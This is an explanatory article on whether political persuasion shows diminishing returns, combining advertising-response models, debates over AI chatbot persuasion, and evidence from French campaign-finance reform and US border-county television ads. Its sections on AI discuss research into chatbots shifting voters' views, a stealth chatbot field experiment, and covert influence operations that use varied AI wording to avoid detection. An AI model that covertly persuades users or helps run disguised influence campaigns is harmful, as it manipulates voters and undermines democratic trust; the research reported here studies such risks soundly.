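# Does political persuasion show diminishing returns to spending and scale?

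## What diminishing returns to persuasion means

Political persuasion is the use of messages to try to change how people vote or what they think about a public question. Candidates, parties, interest groups and foreign governments all do it. They use television and online advertisements, letters, phone calls, home visits and, more recently, text from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In economics, an input has diminishing returns when each additional unit adds less than the one before. A campaign faces diminishing returns if its second million dollars gains fewer votes than its first.

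The response curve relates what a persuader puts in, such as money, messages or computing power, to the votes or attitude change that result. Its slope at any point is the marginal return, the extra effect of the next unit of input. Saturation is the point beyond which more input adds almost nothing. The shape of the curve determines whether ten times the input produces about ten times the votes, as worries about money in politics, and newer worries about AI, often assume.

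### Three kinds of scale

"Scaling up" persuasion can mean reaching more people, sending more messages to the same people, or using a larger AI model to write the messages. These are easily confused, but there is no reason to expect all three to follow the same response curve.

Advertisers distinguish the number of people who see a campaign from the number of messages they see. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Advertising, mathematics of* defines reach as the number of different people or households who see a campaign at least once, frequency as the number of times an average person sees it, and impact as the quality of a single exposure. Multiplying the three gives the weighted number of exposures. On a given budget, an advertiser can increase one of the three by reducing another.

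Reach tends to flatten because additional ads often go to people who have already been reached. The entry cites an old study of the *Saturday Evening Post*, an American magazine, in which thirteen issues reached only 55% more families than one issue did. An advertiser who bought all thirteen was therefore mostly paying for frequency, meaning repeated exposure among the same families. If each issue had gone to a separately drawn random tenth of all families, thirteen issues would have reached about seven and a half times as many families as one.

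Returns also diminish when the same voter sees an advertisement repeatedly. Wesley Hartmann, a marketing researcher at Stanford, told Snyder (2012) that an advertisement has its maximum impact after about three repetitions, and that later ones may still add something, but at increasing cost. This is a rule of thumb from the television era, but it shows why paying to reach the same voter a second time is different from paying to reach a new voter.

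Model scale is the size of an AI model, which researchers usually measure by the computation used in its initial training. A larger model can change a message's impact on the people who read it, but does not by itself change the message's reach or frequency.

### Shapes of the response curve

Political persuasion shows diminishing returns when each additional dollar gains fewer votes than the one before. The curve of votes against spending is then concave, rising steeply at first and flattening as spending grows. If the marginal return were constant, the curve would be a straight line. Most disputes about campaign spending are about how sharply the curve bends and how far along it campaigns already are.

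A logarithmic curve is a particular kind of concave curve, on which equal multiples of the input produce equal gains. Going from 1 unit to 10 adds as much as going from 10 to 100, or from 100 to 1,000. Returns diminish severely per unit, yet the curve has no ceiling. This is roughly the pattern that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, report for model scale, with about 1.6 points of attitude change for each tenfold increase in training computation. Someone whose supply of computation grows tenfold at regular intervals would climb such a curve at a steady pace. So diminishing returns and saturation are separate claims, and evidence for the first is not yet evidence for the second. (A scale that stops at 100 must of course impose a ceiling somewhere.)

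An S-shaped curve starts almost flat, steepens, and then flattens again. The flat start implies a threshold of spending below which advertising has essentially no effect. Returns increase below and around this threshold, so doubling a tiny budget could more than double its effect. In one of the models that the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry describes, steady advertising is best when the response is concave, while spending in bursts is generally better when it is S-shaped.

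Thresholds are hard to observe because advertisers learn by trial and error how much spending is too little, and then avoid spending at that level. The available data therefore come from the upper part of the curve, where S-shaped and concave curves look alike. Vakratsas, Feinberg and colleagues (2004), in *The Shape of Advertising Response Functions Revisited*, tried to get around this by studying young markets. They fitted a model with two states, one in which advertising affects market share and one in which it does not, and let the probability of each state depend on spending and market conditions. They found threshold effects for sport utility vehicles and minivans, where brands were still entering the market, but none for liquid laundry detergent. More competitors made it harder for a brand to cross the threshold.

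Applying this to politics is speculative but reasonable. A presidential nominee is more like the detergent, a familiar product with a large and settled budget. An unknown candidate in a crowded primary may be more like a new minivan. If so, a finding that extra money adds little for the nominee would not necessarily apply to the unknown candidate.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

In a 1992 book on public opinion, the political scientist John Zaller split persuasion into two steps. A person first receives a message, which means encountering it and taking it in, and then accepts or rejects it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are also better at spotting and rejecting the ones that conflict with what they already believe. According to *The RAS Model*, a test of Zaller's theory, the theory predicts that an intense campaign with two equally visible sides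 will split opinion further along party lines, most of all among the best informed.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies the two steps to AI. Chen, Kalla and colleagues point out that almost all research on persuasion by language models had studied only acceptance, by showing people the message and measuring their response. Real campaigns spend heavily just to get people to see the message.

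Economists have a measure that keeps the steps apart. The "persuasion rate" that DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, use throughout their review of the evidence is the share of people who change their behaviour among those who received the message and were not already convinced:

persuasion rate = (difference in behaviour) ÷ (difference in exposure × share left to convince)

Both differences are between a group that the campaign targeted and a comparable group that it did not. In their example, a mailing raises turnout by 1 percentage point, but only 10% of the targeted group received it, and 80% of them would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is therefore 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. A one-point change can come from a weak message that everyone saw or from a very strong one that hardly anyone saw, and a campaign that wants more votes needs a different remedy in each case.

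### A simple model

A small model makes the difference concrete. Suppose a campaign has a budget S and pays c for each impression, meaning one showing of its message to one person. It then buys S/c impressions. Scatter these at random over N voters and each voter sees the message S/(cN) times on average. Some see it several times and some never. Under random scattering the share who never see it is exp(−S/(cN)), where exp is the exponential function, so the share who see it at least once is one minus that. If each person whom the campaign reaches has a chance p of becoming a vote gained, then

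votes gained = N × (1 − exp(−S/(cN))) × p

The part in brackets is Zaller's reception step and p is the acceptance step. (In terms of the persuasion rate, p is that rate multiplied by the share of people left to convince.)

Suppose a campaign targets a million voters at $0.05 per impression and gains the vote of one in a thousand people it reaches (p = 0.001). A budget of $50,000 buys a million impressions, an average of one per voter. These reach about 63% of the voters and gain about 632 votes, at $79 each. A budget of $100,000 gains about 865 votes. The second $50,000 adds only 233 votes, at $215 each, because most of its impressions go to people who have already seen the message. No budget can gain more than 1,000 votes, the number the campaign would gain by reaching every voter.

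The campaign can improve on this in three ways. It can find a cheaper way to make and deliver its messages, which lowers c; a more convincing message, which raises p; or a way to reach people its old methods could not, which raises N. The table shows how the votes gained change when c halves, when p doubles, and when N grows by 500,000.

| Budget | Starting case | Price halved | p doubled | 500,000 more voters within reach |
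|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 95 | 181 | 190 | 97 |
| $50,000 | 632 | 865 | 1,264 | 730 |
| $100,000 | 865 | 982 | 1,729 | 1,105 |
| $200,000 | 982 | 1,000 | 1,963 | 1,396 |
| Ceiling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |

If the price of impressions halves, $50,000 buys as many as $100,000 did before, but the ceiling is still 1,000. The curve shifts left when plotted against dollars and doesn't change when plotted against impressions. Doubling p, or adding voters who were out of reach, produces a different curve with a higher ceiling.

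Cheaper messages help a campaign that has reached few people much more than one that has already saturated its audience. At $5,000 of spending, halving the price and doubling p have about the same effect, because almost every impression still reaches someone new. At $200,000, halving the price adds about 18 votes, while doubling p adds 982.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that differences in exposure usually account for more of the total effect than differences in persuasiveness. Popular online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. This seems right for an ordinary post or video, even with diminishing returns, because it has reached few people and could still reach many more. A presidential campaign in a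 contested state has much less room to expand its exposure, so persuasiveness can matter more there.

The central question about AI and persuasion is whether AI only lowers c or also raises p or N. Most people would agree that AI can write a message for less than a consultant charges, although c also includes the cost of delivery. The disagreement is about p and N. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), for example, forecasts that most people will keep consuming little political news even when AI is everywhere, and that durable change in opinion at scale will remain difficult. In the model's terms, this is a prediction that c will fall while p and N hardly change.

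The model is an illustration, and its vote totals do not estimate what any campaign achieves. The price is realistic, since campaign practitioners told Chen and colleagues that online video advertising cost about $50 per thousand impressions in the 2024 election. The value of p is just a round number. *A Micromodeling Approach to Investigate the Advertising-Sales Relationship* is a precedent for building a curve up from individuals in this way. It derives a firm's total sales response from the reach of its advertisements and the rate at which their effect wears off.

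The model's simplifications bias its results in different directions. Real impressions are concentrated among heavy viewers rather than spread at random, as the magazine study suggests, so real reach probably flattens sooner than the formula implies. The model also assumes that second and third impressions have no effect, which understates their value if people need a few repetitions. It treats p as the same for everyone, whereas Zaller's theory implies that the people who are easiest to reach are often the hardest to persuade. Finally, it leaves out the fading of effects over time and the opponent's campaign.

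A common shortcut is to estimate the cost per vote by dividing the cost of an impression by its effect. Chen and colleagues' figure of $100 per vote for video advertisements comes from this kind of calculation. The shortcut gives the cost at the start of the curve, where every impression reaches a new person. In the model, a vote costs $50 at that point, but the next vote costs about $370 once the campaign has spent $100,000.

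### Why a shift in attitude is not a vote

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from survey experiments, which are randomized trials inside a questionnaire. The researchers usually pay the participants and make sure they see the message. Participants then rate their agreement with a political statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100, where one point is one percentage point. The persuasion effect is the average difference between the people who got the message and a comparable group who did not. An effect of 10 points is therefore a difference in average agreement, and it doesn't mean that the message would change one vote in ten.

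One problem is that survey experiments ensure that participants see the message. Chen and colleagues asked twelve academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in their survey experiment would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. With estimates this far apart, nobody has a reliable rate for converting survey effects into the effects of real ads.

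A shift in someone's position on an attitude scale also may not change which candidate they vote for. Someone whose support for a tax rises from 20 to 30 still opposes it, and may have picked a candidate for other reasons. An average shift of 10 points could gain many votes or none, depending on how many people were close to changing sides. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) includes the caution that AI's persuasiveness may differ for higher-stakes outcomes such as the choice of a candidate.

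Ranking AI systems by how much they change attitudes may be a poor guide to which of them would gain votes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions, and measured both support for the petition and whether people went on to sign it. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other, but the versions of the AI that shifted attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight in the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero. These results do not prove that attitudes and actions are unrelated, because eight or fifteen versions are few for estimating a correlation. In the second study,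 the effects on signing also varied little, all falling between 16 and 24 percentage points, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. Election campaigns can likewise win over opponents or get supporters to vote. In a two-candidate race, an opponent who switches sides adds two votes to the margin, while a supporter who would have stayed home adds one.

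## Three views of what AI does to political persuasion

Researchers and commentators disagree about whether AI only makes political messages cheaper or also makes them more persuasive and extends their reach. The attention view is that cheaper messages change little because voters have little attention to spare and their loyalties are mostly settled. The moving-limit view is that the limit on persuasion is rising, because conversations with AI shift people's views more than earlier methods did and AI is still improving. The price view is that cheap persuasion matters even if it works no better than before, because people who could not afford to persuade voters now can. Some researchers hold more than one of these views, and a few have changed their emphasis as AI models improved.

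### The attention view

Simon and Altay (2025) give the fullest statement of the attention view in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. Felix Simon, at Oxford, studies the effects of AI on society, and Sacha Altay is a psychologist at Zurich who works on misinformation. The paper is mostly about misinformation, but its argument also applies to ordinary campaign messages. For AI-generated content to sway an election, someone must produce it, voters must notice it, and it must then change their minds. Simon and Altay accept that people will produce it, and even assume, for the sake of argument, that they will use AI only to produce misinformation.

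Simon and Altay describe attention as "the main bottleneck". People have limited time, and political messages compete with entertainment as well as with each other. During an election voters already receive more messages than they can take in, so one more is "another drop in the ocean". Extra supply has an effect only if people want more than they can get. Simon and Altay see no such shortage, since the internet already holds a lot of low-quality political content that hardly anyone reads, and people who consume misinformation tend to look for it.

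The same reasoning applies to personalised messages. AI makes it cheap to write a different advertisement for every voter, but *Don't Panic (Yet)* points out that platforms still charge to show each one. A campaign also needs accurate, current data about each person, which small parties often cannot afford and many countries restrict.

The other half of the argument is that party loyalty often forms early in life and then shapes how people judge political information. When people learn something new, they usually adjust their views slightly and keep voting as before. Here Simon and Altay draw on a long tradition of research on campaign effects, including a 2017 review by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who estimated that campaign contact has an average effect of about zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections.

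Simon and Altay think people can be persuaded. When Queen Elizabeth II died, almost everyone quickly came to believe it, because they trusted journalists on this kind of news and the journalists agreed. Strong arguments also change minds, and Simon and Altay accept that chatbots can supply them. But trust is hard to manufacture. A shorter version for the Reuters Institute, *Generative AI and elections*, compares a poor phone video shared by the BBC with a polished one from an ordinary user. The BBC's video will have far more impact, and AI can improve the picture but not the reputation of whoever posts it.

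One objection is that people may come to trust an AI companion as they would a friend. Simon and Altay reply that even romantic partners seldom argue each other into new political views, so an AI companion is unlikely to do better. But they explain that couples tend to agree about politics from the start, which leaves little for either partner to change. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about a trusted AI companion that argues for views the user doesn't share.

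Since 2025, the attention view has come to depend less on whether people accept an AI's arguments and more on whether they hear them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI models have become very good at changing minds in conversation, and mainly doubts that anyone can easily turn this into real-world influence. Altay had already made a similar concession in Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, saying that the effects in the new experiments were much bigger than those of classic campaigns, and closer to what experts achieve when they talk to people one on one.

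Every campaign and intelligence agency can now use AI models that out-argue skilled humans in studies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if this skill carried over to real politics, its effects should be showing by now, and finds no evidence of them. This absence is some evidence against predictions of an upheaval, but much weaker evidence against a modest effect, because a shift of a point or so in vote share is very hard to trace to a cause, and people who run covert campaigns try not to leave evidence.

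Simon and Altay limit their claims to broadly democratic countries and call the evidence thin in some respects, partly because platforms and AI companies give outside researchers little data. They also say AI content could have a stronger impact where few messages circulate, although they see no clear reason why it would outperform content that people make.

### The moving-limit view

The attention view relies heavily on studies of advertisements and other traditional campaign contact. Those who hold the moving-limit view think that a conversation with an AI is a different kind of tool, so the old results do not show how far it can move people. Their argument has four premises:

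1. A conversation with an AI changes attitudes more, per person, than an advertisement or another static message (a fixed text or video).
2. It does so because the AI can respond to what this particular person says, and can produce relevant facts and arguments faster than any human.
3. Developers can make AI models more persuasive still, through larger models and especially through post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text.
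4. Many people already talk to chatbots, so a persuader need not pay to reach each of them.

If all four are true, a campaign could win more votes from the same audience than any earlier campaign could, and the number of votes won would keep growing.

Hackenburg and colleagues, in their 2025 experiments on what makes chatbots persuasive, argue for the first three premises. They found conversation more persuasive than a static AI-written message, and suggest that persuaders may routinely switch to conversation. They attribute much of the advantage to information, because the chatbots that made the most checkable claims tended to persuade the most. They inferred from this that AI might become more persuasive than even elite human persuaders. In a 2026 follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI did surpass them, but it lost its lead over coached champion debaters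 when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, argue that AI is still improving. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between an AI and human campaign messages when people had to pay attention to both. Chen, Kalla and Le found that newer models did better than campaign advertisements, and they credit the general advance in AI capabilities. But they disagree with Hackenburg's team about the cause of the advantage, because telling the AI to concentrate on facts made some models more persuasive and others less so. The second premise is therefore less certain than the first, and both groups could be right that AI persuades well even if neither knows exactly why.

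Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates around recent national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that the chatbots had more effect on people who initially opposed the candidate than on those who already supported them. If settled loyalties were a firm barrier, opponents should have moved least. However, opponents also had more room to move on the 0 to 100 scale, so the comparison somewhat overstates the chatbots' ability to overcome loyalty. Vargiu and Nai conclude that persuasion by AI "operates on a different scale" from political advertising, but they caution that these were controlled experiments and that real voters can ignore a chatbot.

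The attention view denies the fourth premise most directly. The best support for that premise is that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, whereas a campaign that builds its own chatbot must still persuade voters to talk to it. Chen, Kalla and Le worry about someone gaining control of assistants that people treat as authorities on elections. That person would gain an audience that already trusts the source, which Simon and Altay think propagandists lack.

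Hackenburg and colleagues concede three limits. Making models ever larger may become too expensive. People may have a hard psychological limit on how far anyone can persuade them, in which case the ceiling on persuasion would rise for a while and then stop. Perhaps most important, in their view, voters may not choose to sit through long, demanding political conversations unless they are paid. This last limit is close to the attention view.

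### The price view

Even if AI persuades no better than a competent campaign worker and voters are as distracted as ever, its lower price could still change who takes part in politics and where. Josh Goldstein and colleagues made this case in a 2023 report on influence operations, which are covert or deceptive attempts to sway a target audience's opinions. They expected language models to bring such operations within reach of new actors and to make costly tactics, such as writing personalised messages, much cheaper. An AI can also word every message differently, which removes the copied text that often exposes a covert campaign.

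The simple model of reach and acceptance shows why newcomers would gain most. A campaign that values a vote at v dollars should keep buying impressions until the next vote would cost more than v. It then stops after reaching

share of voters reached = 1 − c ÷ (v × p)

where c is again the price of an impression and p the chance of gaining a vote from each person reached. If the very first vote costs more than v, it buys nothing.

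In the earlier example of a million voters, the first vote costs $50. A rich party that values a vote at $500 reaches 90% of the voters and gains 900 votes, while a local group that values a vote at $30 stays out. If the price of impressions halves, the party reaches 95% and gains 50 more votes. The group now enters the race, spending about $4,600 and gaining about 167 votes. The figures are invented, but on any concave curve a price cut may determine whether a small campaign starts at all.

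In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Bailey and Torres (2025) apply this to legitimate campaigns. They expect cheap chatbots to offer the kind of personal, trusted contact that once took a large budget and staff, so campaigns with little money may be at less of a disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues give a technical reason to take this seriously. They used extra training to make a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so a persuader may not need the most expensive AI or permission from the company that built it.

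This could matter most in neglected races. In races below the presidency, voters may know little about the candidates and hear from few campaigns. This resembles Simon and Altay's own exception for places where few messages circulate. Someone who could never have afforded staff for hundreds of small races might use AI to take part in all of them, and might face no organised reply in many.

The price view also covers outreach on a scale that nobody could afford before. Campaigns already send billions of text messages in an American election cycle, but they have never had enough people to hold a real conversation with everyone who might reply. AI removes that shortage. In October 2026 CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that campaigns were trying AI texting to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them. Chen, Kalla and Le also raise the possibility of flooding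 social media with AI-written posts, which might have effects similar to those of direct conversation on a much larger scale.

AI does little to lower the cost of delivering an online advertisement, which weakens this view. The argument is much stronger for activities in which human labour was the main expense, such as answering texts, posting in online discussions or writing in a language that the persuader doesn't speak. If many newcomers arrive at once, they also compete for the same voters' attention and may drive its price back up.

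### What the three views share

Everyone in this debate agrees that AI makes political messages cheaper to produce, that a message has no direct effect on someone who never encounters it, and that AI can change political attitudes in controlled conversations with willing participants. All three views are also compatible with diminishing returns. The price view depends on them, because they are the reason a price cut benefits rich and poor campaigns by different amounts.

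The moving-limit and price views can both be true, since the first is about p and the second mainly about c. The attention view is harder to combine with either, but part of the conflict comes from people answering different questions. Simon and Altay ask whether AI has swung national elections in democracies, or soon will. Hackenburg and colleagues ask how persuasive an AI can be once someone is talking to it. Goldstein and colleagues ask who will be able to run a covert campaign. The best-supported parts of their answers are compatible.

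Some of the confusion comes from how persuasion is defined. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, counts capturing attention and building relationships as persuasive skills, along with winning arguments. By that definition, an AI that argues very well but can't get people to listen is not yet a very good persuader. Linch judges that current AI is more persuasive than professionals in lab settings but probably not in the real world.

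Kalla's work supports more than one of these views. He co-wrote the 2017 review that the attention view relies on and the 2026 paper that found AI more persuasive than campaign advertisements. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, November 2026) reports a field experiment, a randomized trial in people's ordinary surroundings, in which a chatbot argued against its users' views whenever the subject came up naturally. The chatbot had little effect over eight weeks. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

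### Where they part

Seven disagreements about facts separate the three views.

1. Have returns to campaign advertising flattened? The attention view expects that they have, at least in prominent races. If well-funded campaigns could still gain many votes by buying more advertisements, then a fall in price would help them too, and AI would matter more than either the attention view or the price view implies.

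2. How far does one campaign contact move a voter? This sets the starting point for any improvement. An AI that doubles an effect of almost nothing still achieves almost nothing, whereas doubling a one-point effect could decide a close election. The answer may also differ between a presidential race and a contest that few people follow.

3. What do repeated messages add? Sending more messages to the same people is pointless if the later ones do nothing. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a claim they have heard before, but Simon and Altay doubt that this carries over to politics, where listeners often distrust the source. How quickly effects fade matters as well, because a persuader may need repetition just to keep what the first message gained.

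4. Do larger AI models persuade more? If size is what counts, the advantage goes to whoever can pay for the biggest models. If post-training counts for more, a poorly funded group with a small model may do nearly as well, which would favour the price view.

5. Does conversation with an AI persuade more than campaign advertising? The moving-limit view needs the answer to be yes, and by enough to survive outside a survey. The price view can manage with a tie.

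6. Will exposure stay scarce? This is probably the most important of the seven, because the attention view now rests largely on it and its opponents concede much of the point. A great deal depends on whether persuaders must lure voters to a chatbot or can reach them through assistants they already use.

7. Do rivals cancel each other out? If both parties use equally good AI on the same voters, much of the effect on the result could disappear even though each side persuades people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises the opposite possibility, that the side with access to the best AI beats a rival with the stronger case. The price view has most to gain from contests in which only one side turns up.

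## Whether more campaign advertising still gains votes

The best evidence from American television suggests that extra campaign ads still gain votes, and that the gain per ad shrinks only at very high volumes. The gain is tiny for a presidential candidate and up to nineteen times as large for a candidate for a minor state office. In presidential races, the evidence fits better with every ad having a small effect at a high price than with the common view that early ads work and later ones are wasted.

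### Why raw spending figures mislead

Candidates who spend more tend to win more votes, but this is weak evidence of how much the spending helps. Donors like to back likely winners, so a popular candidate raises more money and would have done well anyway. That makes spending look more effective than it is. Incumbents spend most when they are in danger of losing, which makes their spending look useless or even harmful. Because these biases run in opposite directions, no standard adjustment can correct the raw figures.

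In 1978 the political scientist Gary Jacobson found that challengers for Congress gained many votes by spending more, while incumbents gained few. Diminishing returns could explain this, since voters already know the incumbent, but so could the tendency of incumbents to spend more when they are in danger of losing. Jacobson tried to separate the two explanations with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect the vote only by changing how much a candidate spends. Challengers still seemed to get more for their money, though later researchers argued that he had underestimated the effect of incumbents' spending.

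In 1994, the economist Steven Levitt studied congressional races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, to see whether changes in spending between contests went with changes in votes. This comparison removes the effect of anything fixed about the candidates or the district, such as charm or a lopsided electorate. Levitt found that spending by either candidate had little effect. His method can't account for things that change between elections, such as a scandal that drives away both voters and donors.

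In 1998, the political scientist Alan Gerber returned to instrumental variables, this time for Senate races. His instruments included the challenger's personal wealth and the state's voting-age population, and he found that incumbents' spending was about as effective as challengers'. Gordon and Hartmann (2013), in *Advertising Effects in Presidential Elections*, see weaknesses in both instruments. Voters may take a candidate's wealth as a sign of ability, in which case it affects the vote directly. A larger population gives a candidate more potential donors, but also more voters to reach.

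In 2004 Gerber compared the predictions of several prominent studies of campaign spending. Gordon and Hartmann report that the predictions differed by more than a factor of ten depending on the statistical method. The older studies disagreed too much about whether spending works at all to establish whether its returns diminish.

### A change in French law

A change in the law can take money away from some candidates but not others, which a researcher cannot do. In January 1995 France banned companies and other organisations from donating to candidates. The ban first applied in the unexpectedly early legislative election of 1997. Some candidates had relied heavily on these donations, while others in the same party had not. According to VoxEU's *How money can turn electoral results upside down*, each euro that a candidate had received from corporations in 1993 was associated with a fall of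 about €0.60 in total revenue by 1997, so candidates replaced less than half of what they lost.

In *The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote*, Bekkouche, Cagé and Dewitte (2020) compared candidates within each party and found that those who lost more money did worse. They combined this with data on every French legislative election since 1993 and every British general election from 1997 to 2017. When a candidate's share of all spending in a district rose by one percentage point, which cost €500 to €1,000, their vote share rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

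The price of an extra vote ran from €2 to €93, depending on the party, the country and the year. It was up to ten times as high for extreme parties as for mainstream ones, and far-right campaigns gained more votes per euro in districts where voting for the far right carried less stigma. An earlier French study, *The Price of a Vote* (Bekkouche and Cagé, 2018), put the average at about €6 in legislative elections and €32 in municipal ones. François, Visser and Wilner also used the French reforms, but called the effect of spending "petit" (small) in the title of their 2022 article.

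Bekkouche and colleagues find diminishing returns, and suggest that this is why studies of the United States and Israel, where campaigns spend heavily, find so little effect. British and French candidates certainly spend less. Both countries ban political advertising on television and radio, and both cap spending. In 2017 a British candidate in an urban constituency with 70,000 voters could spend no more than £12,900. But countries differ in many other ways, including how many parties compete, so the explanation is plausible but cannot be tested with the French and British data.

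### Neighbours who see different ads

American television offers a better test because regulation happens to expose some similar neighbouring counties to very different numbers of campaign ads. The ratings company Nielsen assigns nearly every county to one of 210 media markets, and cable companies must carry the local stations of the market they serve. Campaigns buy ads for a whole market at a time. Fayette and Shelby counties, on either side of a market boundary in rural Illinois, each have about 22,000 people and similar incomes. Before the 2008 election, stations in Fayette's market, centred on St. Louis, aired thousands of presidential ads, while those in Shelby's aired fewer than twenty.

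In *Political Advertising and Election Results*, Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018) studied pairs of neighbouring counties in different media markets during the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. They tested whether the difference in votes between two neighbours changed from one election to the next as the difference in advertising changed. Border counties hold on average only about 5% of their market's population, so campaigns are unlikely to plan their advertising around them. Seeing about 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other moved the margin about half a percentage point toward that candidate. Advertising had almost no effect on total turnout.

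Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, extended the method to more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. These included five presidential elections, 331 races for the Senate, 226 for governor, 3,859 for the House and 237 for other state offices. They measured advertising as the number of ads for the Democrat minus the number for the Republican over the last 64 days of the campaign, including ads by parties and outside groups.

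In their presidential results, a 100-ad advantage was associated with an extra 0.158 points of vote share when they adjusted only for the election year. The figure fell to 0.018 when they compared neighbouring counties and allowed for each county's usual leaning. Almost nine-tenths of the apparent effect came from something other than the ads, probably in large part from campaigns advertising where they expected to do well.

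Sides and colleagues also ran the analysis on all counties with advertising data, comparing counties within the same state and year. They consider the border comparison more rigorous, but it covers fewer places and leaves out most big cities. As a check, they tested whether future advertising was associated with past results, which would have meant that some hidden trend was driving both, and found that it was not. The table gives the gain in the Democrat's share of the two-party vote from a 100-ad advantage, along with how many ads the average county's stations aired for the Democrat.

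| Office | Ads for the Democrat, average county | Gain in points, border counties | Gain in points, all counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 1,579 | 0.018 | 0.027 |
| Senate | 1,758 | 0.038 | 0.055 |
| Governor | 1,779 | 0.055 | 0.087 |
| House | 449 | 0.084 | 0.091 |
| Attorney general | 305 | 0.192 | 0.260 |
| State treasurer | 88 | 0.352 | 0.337 |

At the border-county rates, a presidential candidate would need about 5,600 more ads than the opponent to gain one point of vote share, while a candidate for state treasurer would need about 280 more. Races for treasurer have so little advertising that few candidates get near that lead, so the largest swings that occur in practice differ less across offices than the table suggests. Going from an extreme Republican advertising advantage to an extreme Democratic one shifted vote share by about half a point in presidential races, 1.35 points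 in races for governor and 1.5 points in races for treasurer.

### Why lesser offices respond more

There are two possible explanations for the table. Advertising might have the same response curve for every office, with treasurer candidates advertising so little that more ads still gain many votes, and presidential candidates advertising so much that more ads gain few. Or each office might have its own curve, because voters are easier to persuade about people they don't know.

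Results from Senate and governor's races support the second explanation. These races had slightly more advertising than presidential races in the average county, yet each ad gained two to three times as many votes. The averages are an imperfect comparison because presidential campaigns concentrate their ads in contested states and ignore the rest, but the volume of advertising clearly can't explain the whole difference. Both explanations may apply to treasurers' races, which had 88 ads.

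Surveys also support the idea that familiarity matters. In the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, only 1% of people could not say how warmly they felt about the presidential candidates, compared with 20% for Senate candidates and 31% for House candidates. Sides and colleagues found that advertising reduced these gaps in knowledge much more for House and Senate candidates than for presidential ones. It also had a larger effect on how much people liked the House and Senate candidates. In the simple model described earlier, this means p is higher when voters are unfamiliar with the candidate.

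Spenkuch and Toniatti think presidential ads work mostly by changing who turns out. They used the addresses and voting records of millions of registered voters to compare people living close to each other on either side of a market boundary. On the side with fewer Democratic ads, registered Democrats were five to six percentage points less likely to vote than registered Republicans. The gap was almost two points smaller on the side where people saw about twenty more ads favouring the Democrat. Ads seem to have brought out one party's supporters and discouraged the other's, which would leave total turnout unchanged.

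Sides and colleagues looked for the same pattern in county-level turnout and found none in the border counties. They also point out that Democrats who turn out because of a presidential ad will usually vote for the party's other candidates too. If presidential ads raised Democratic turnout, they should therefore also have helped Democrats running for the Senate, but in the border comparison they did not. This seems to rule out turnout as the explanation for the large effects in lower-level races. It is less decisive for presidential ads, because their total effect is so small that any spillover would be hard to detect.

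### What a vote costs

Sides and colleagues estimate that a vote gained through television costs about $365 in a presidential race, $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a race for governor. They based these figures on the average price of an ad in 2016, the average population of the markets where campaigns advertised, and the effects from the border counties. By these estimates, a $10 million spending advantage in one state gains a presidential candidate about 27,000 votes, enough to have changed the result in Michigan, Wisconsin, Nevada, Maine or New Hampshire in 2016. A $2 million advantage in a Senate race gains about 10,000 votes.

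For the 2008 presidential election, Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate a cost of about $170 per vote, less than half the estimate of Sides and colleagues, though the two teams found nearly the same effect per ad. Part of the gap may come from airtime prices, which the teams took from different elections, but much of it probably comes from how they counted votes. Spenkuch and Toniatti divided the $366 million that the two campaigns spent by about 2.2 million votes. They counted changes in the margin between the candidates, so a voter who switches sides counts twice. If everyone whom the ads affected had switched, the cost would be about $330 per person, close to the estimate of Sides and colleagues, who appear to count only the votes that the advertiser gains.

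These are also average costs, which equal the cost of the next vote only if returns are constant. Both calculations assume that they are.

### Whether the returns have flattened

Sides and colleagues checked the assumption of constant returns by plotting vote share against advertising advantage, adjusting for place and year. The points lay fairly close to a straight line for every office. A more detailed test in their appendix showed little sign of diminishing returns except at very high volumes, where extra ads still almost always gained votes. Spenkuch and Toniatti, in an appendix to their own paper, also found roughly constant returns to the number of ads people saw.

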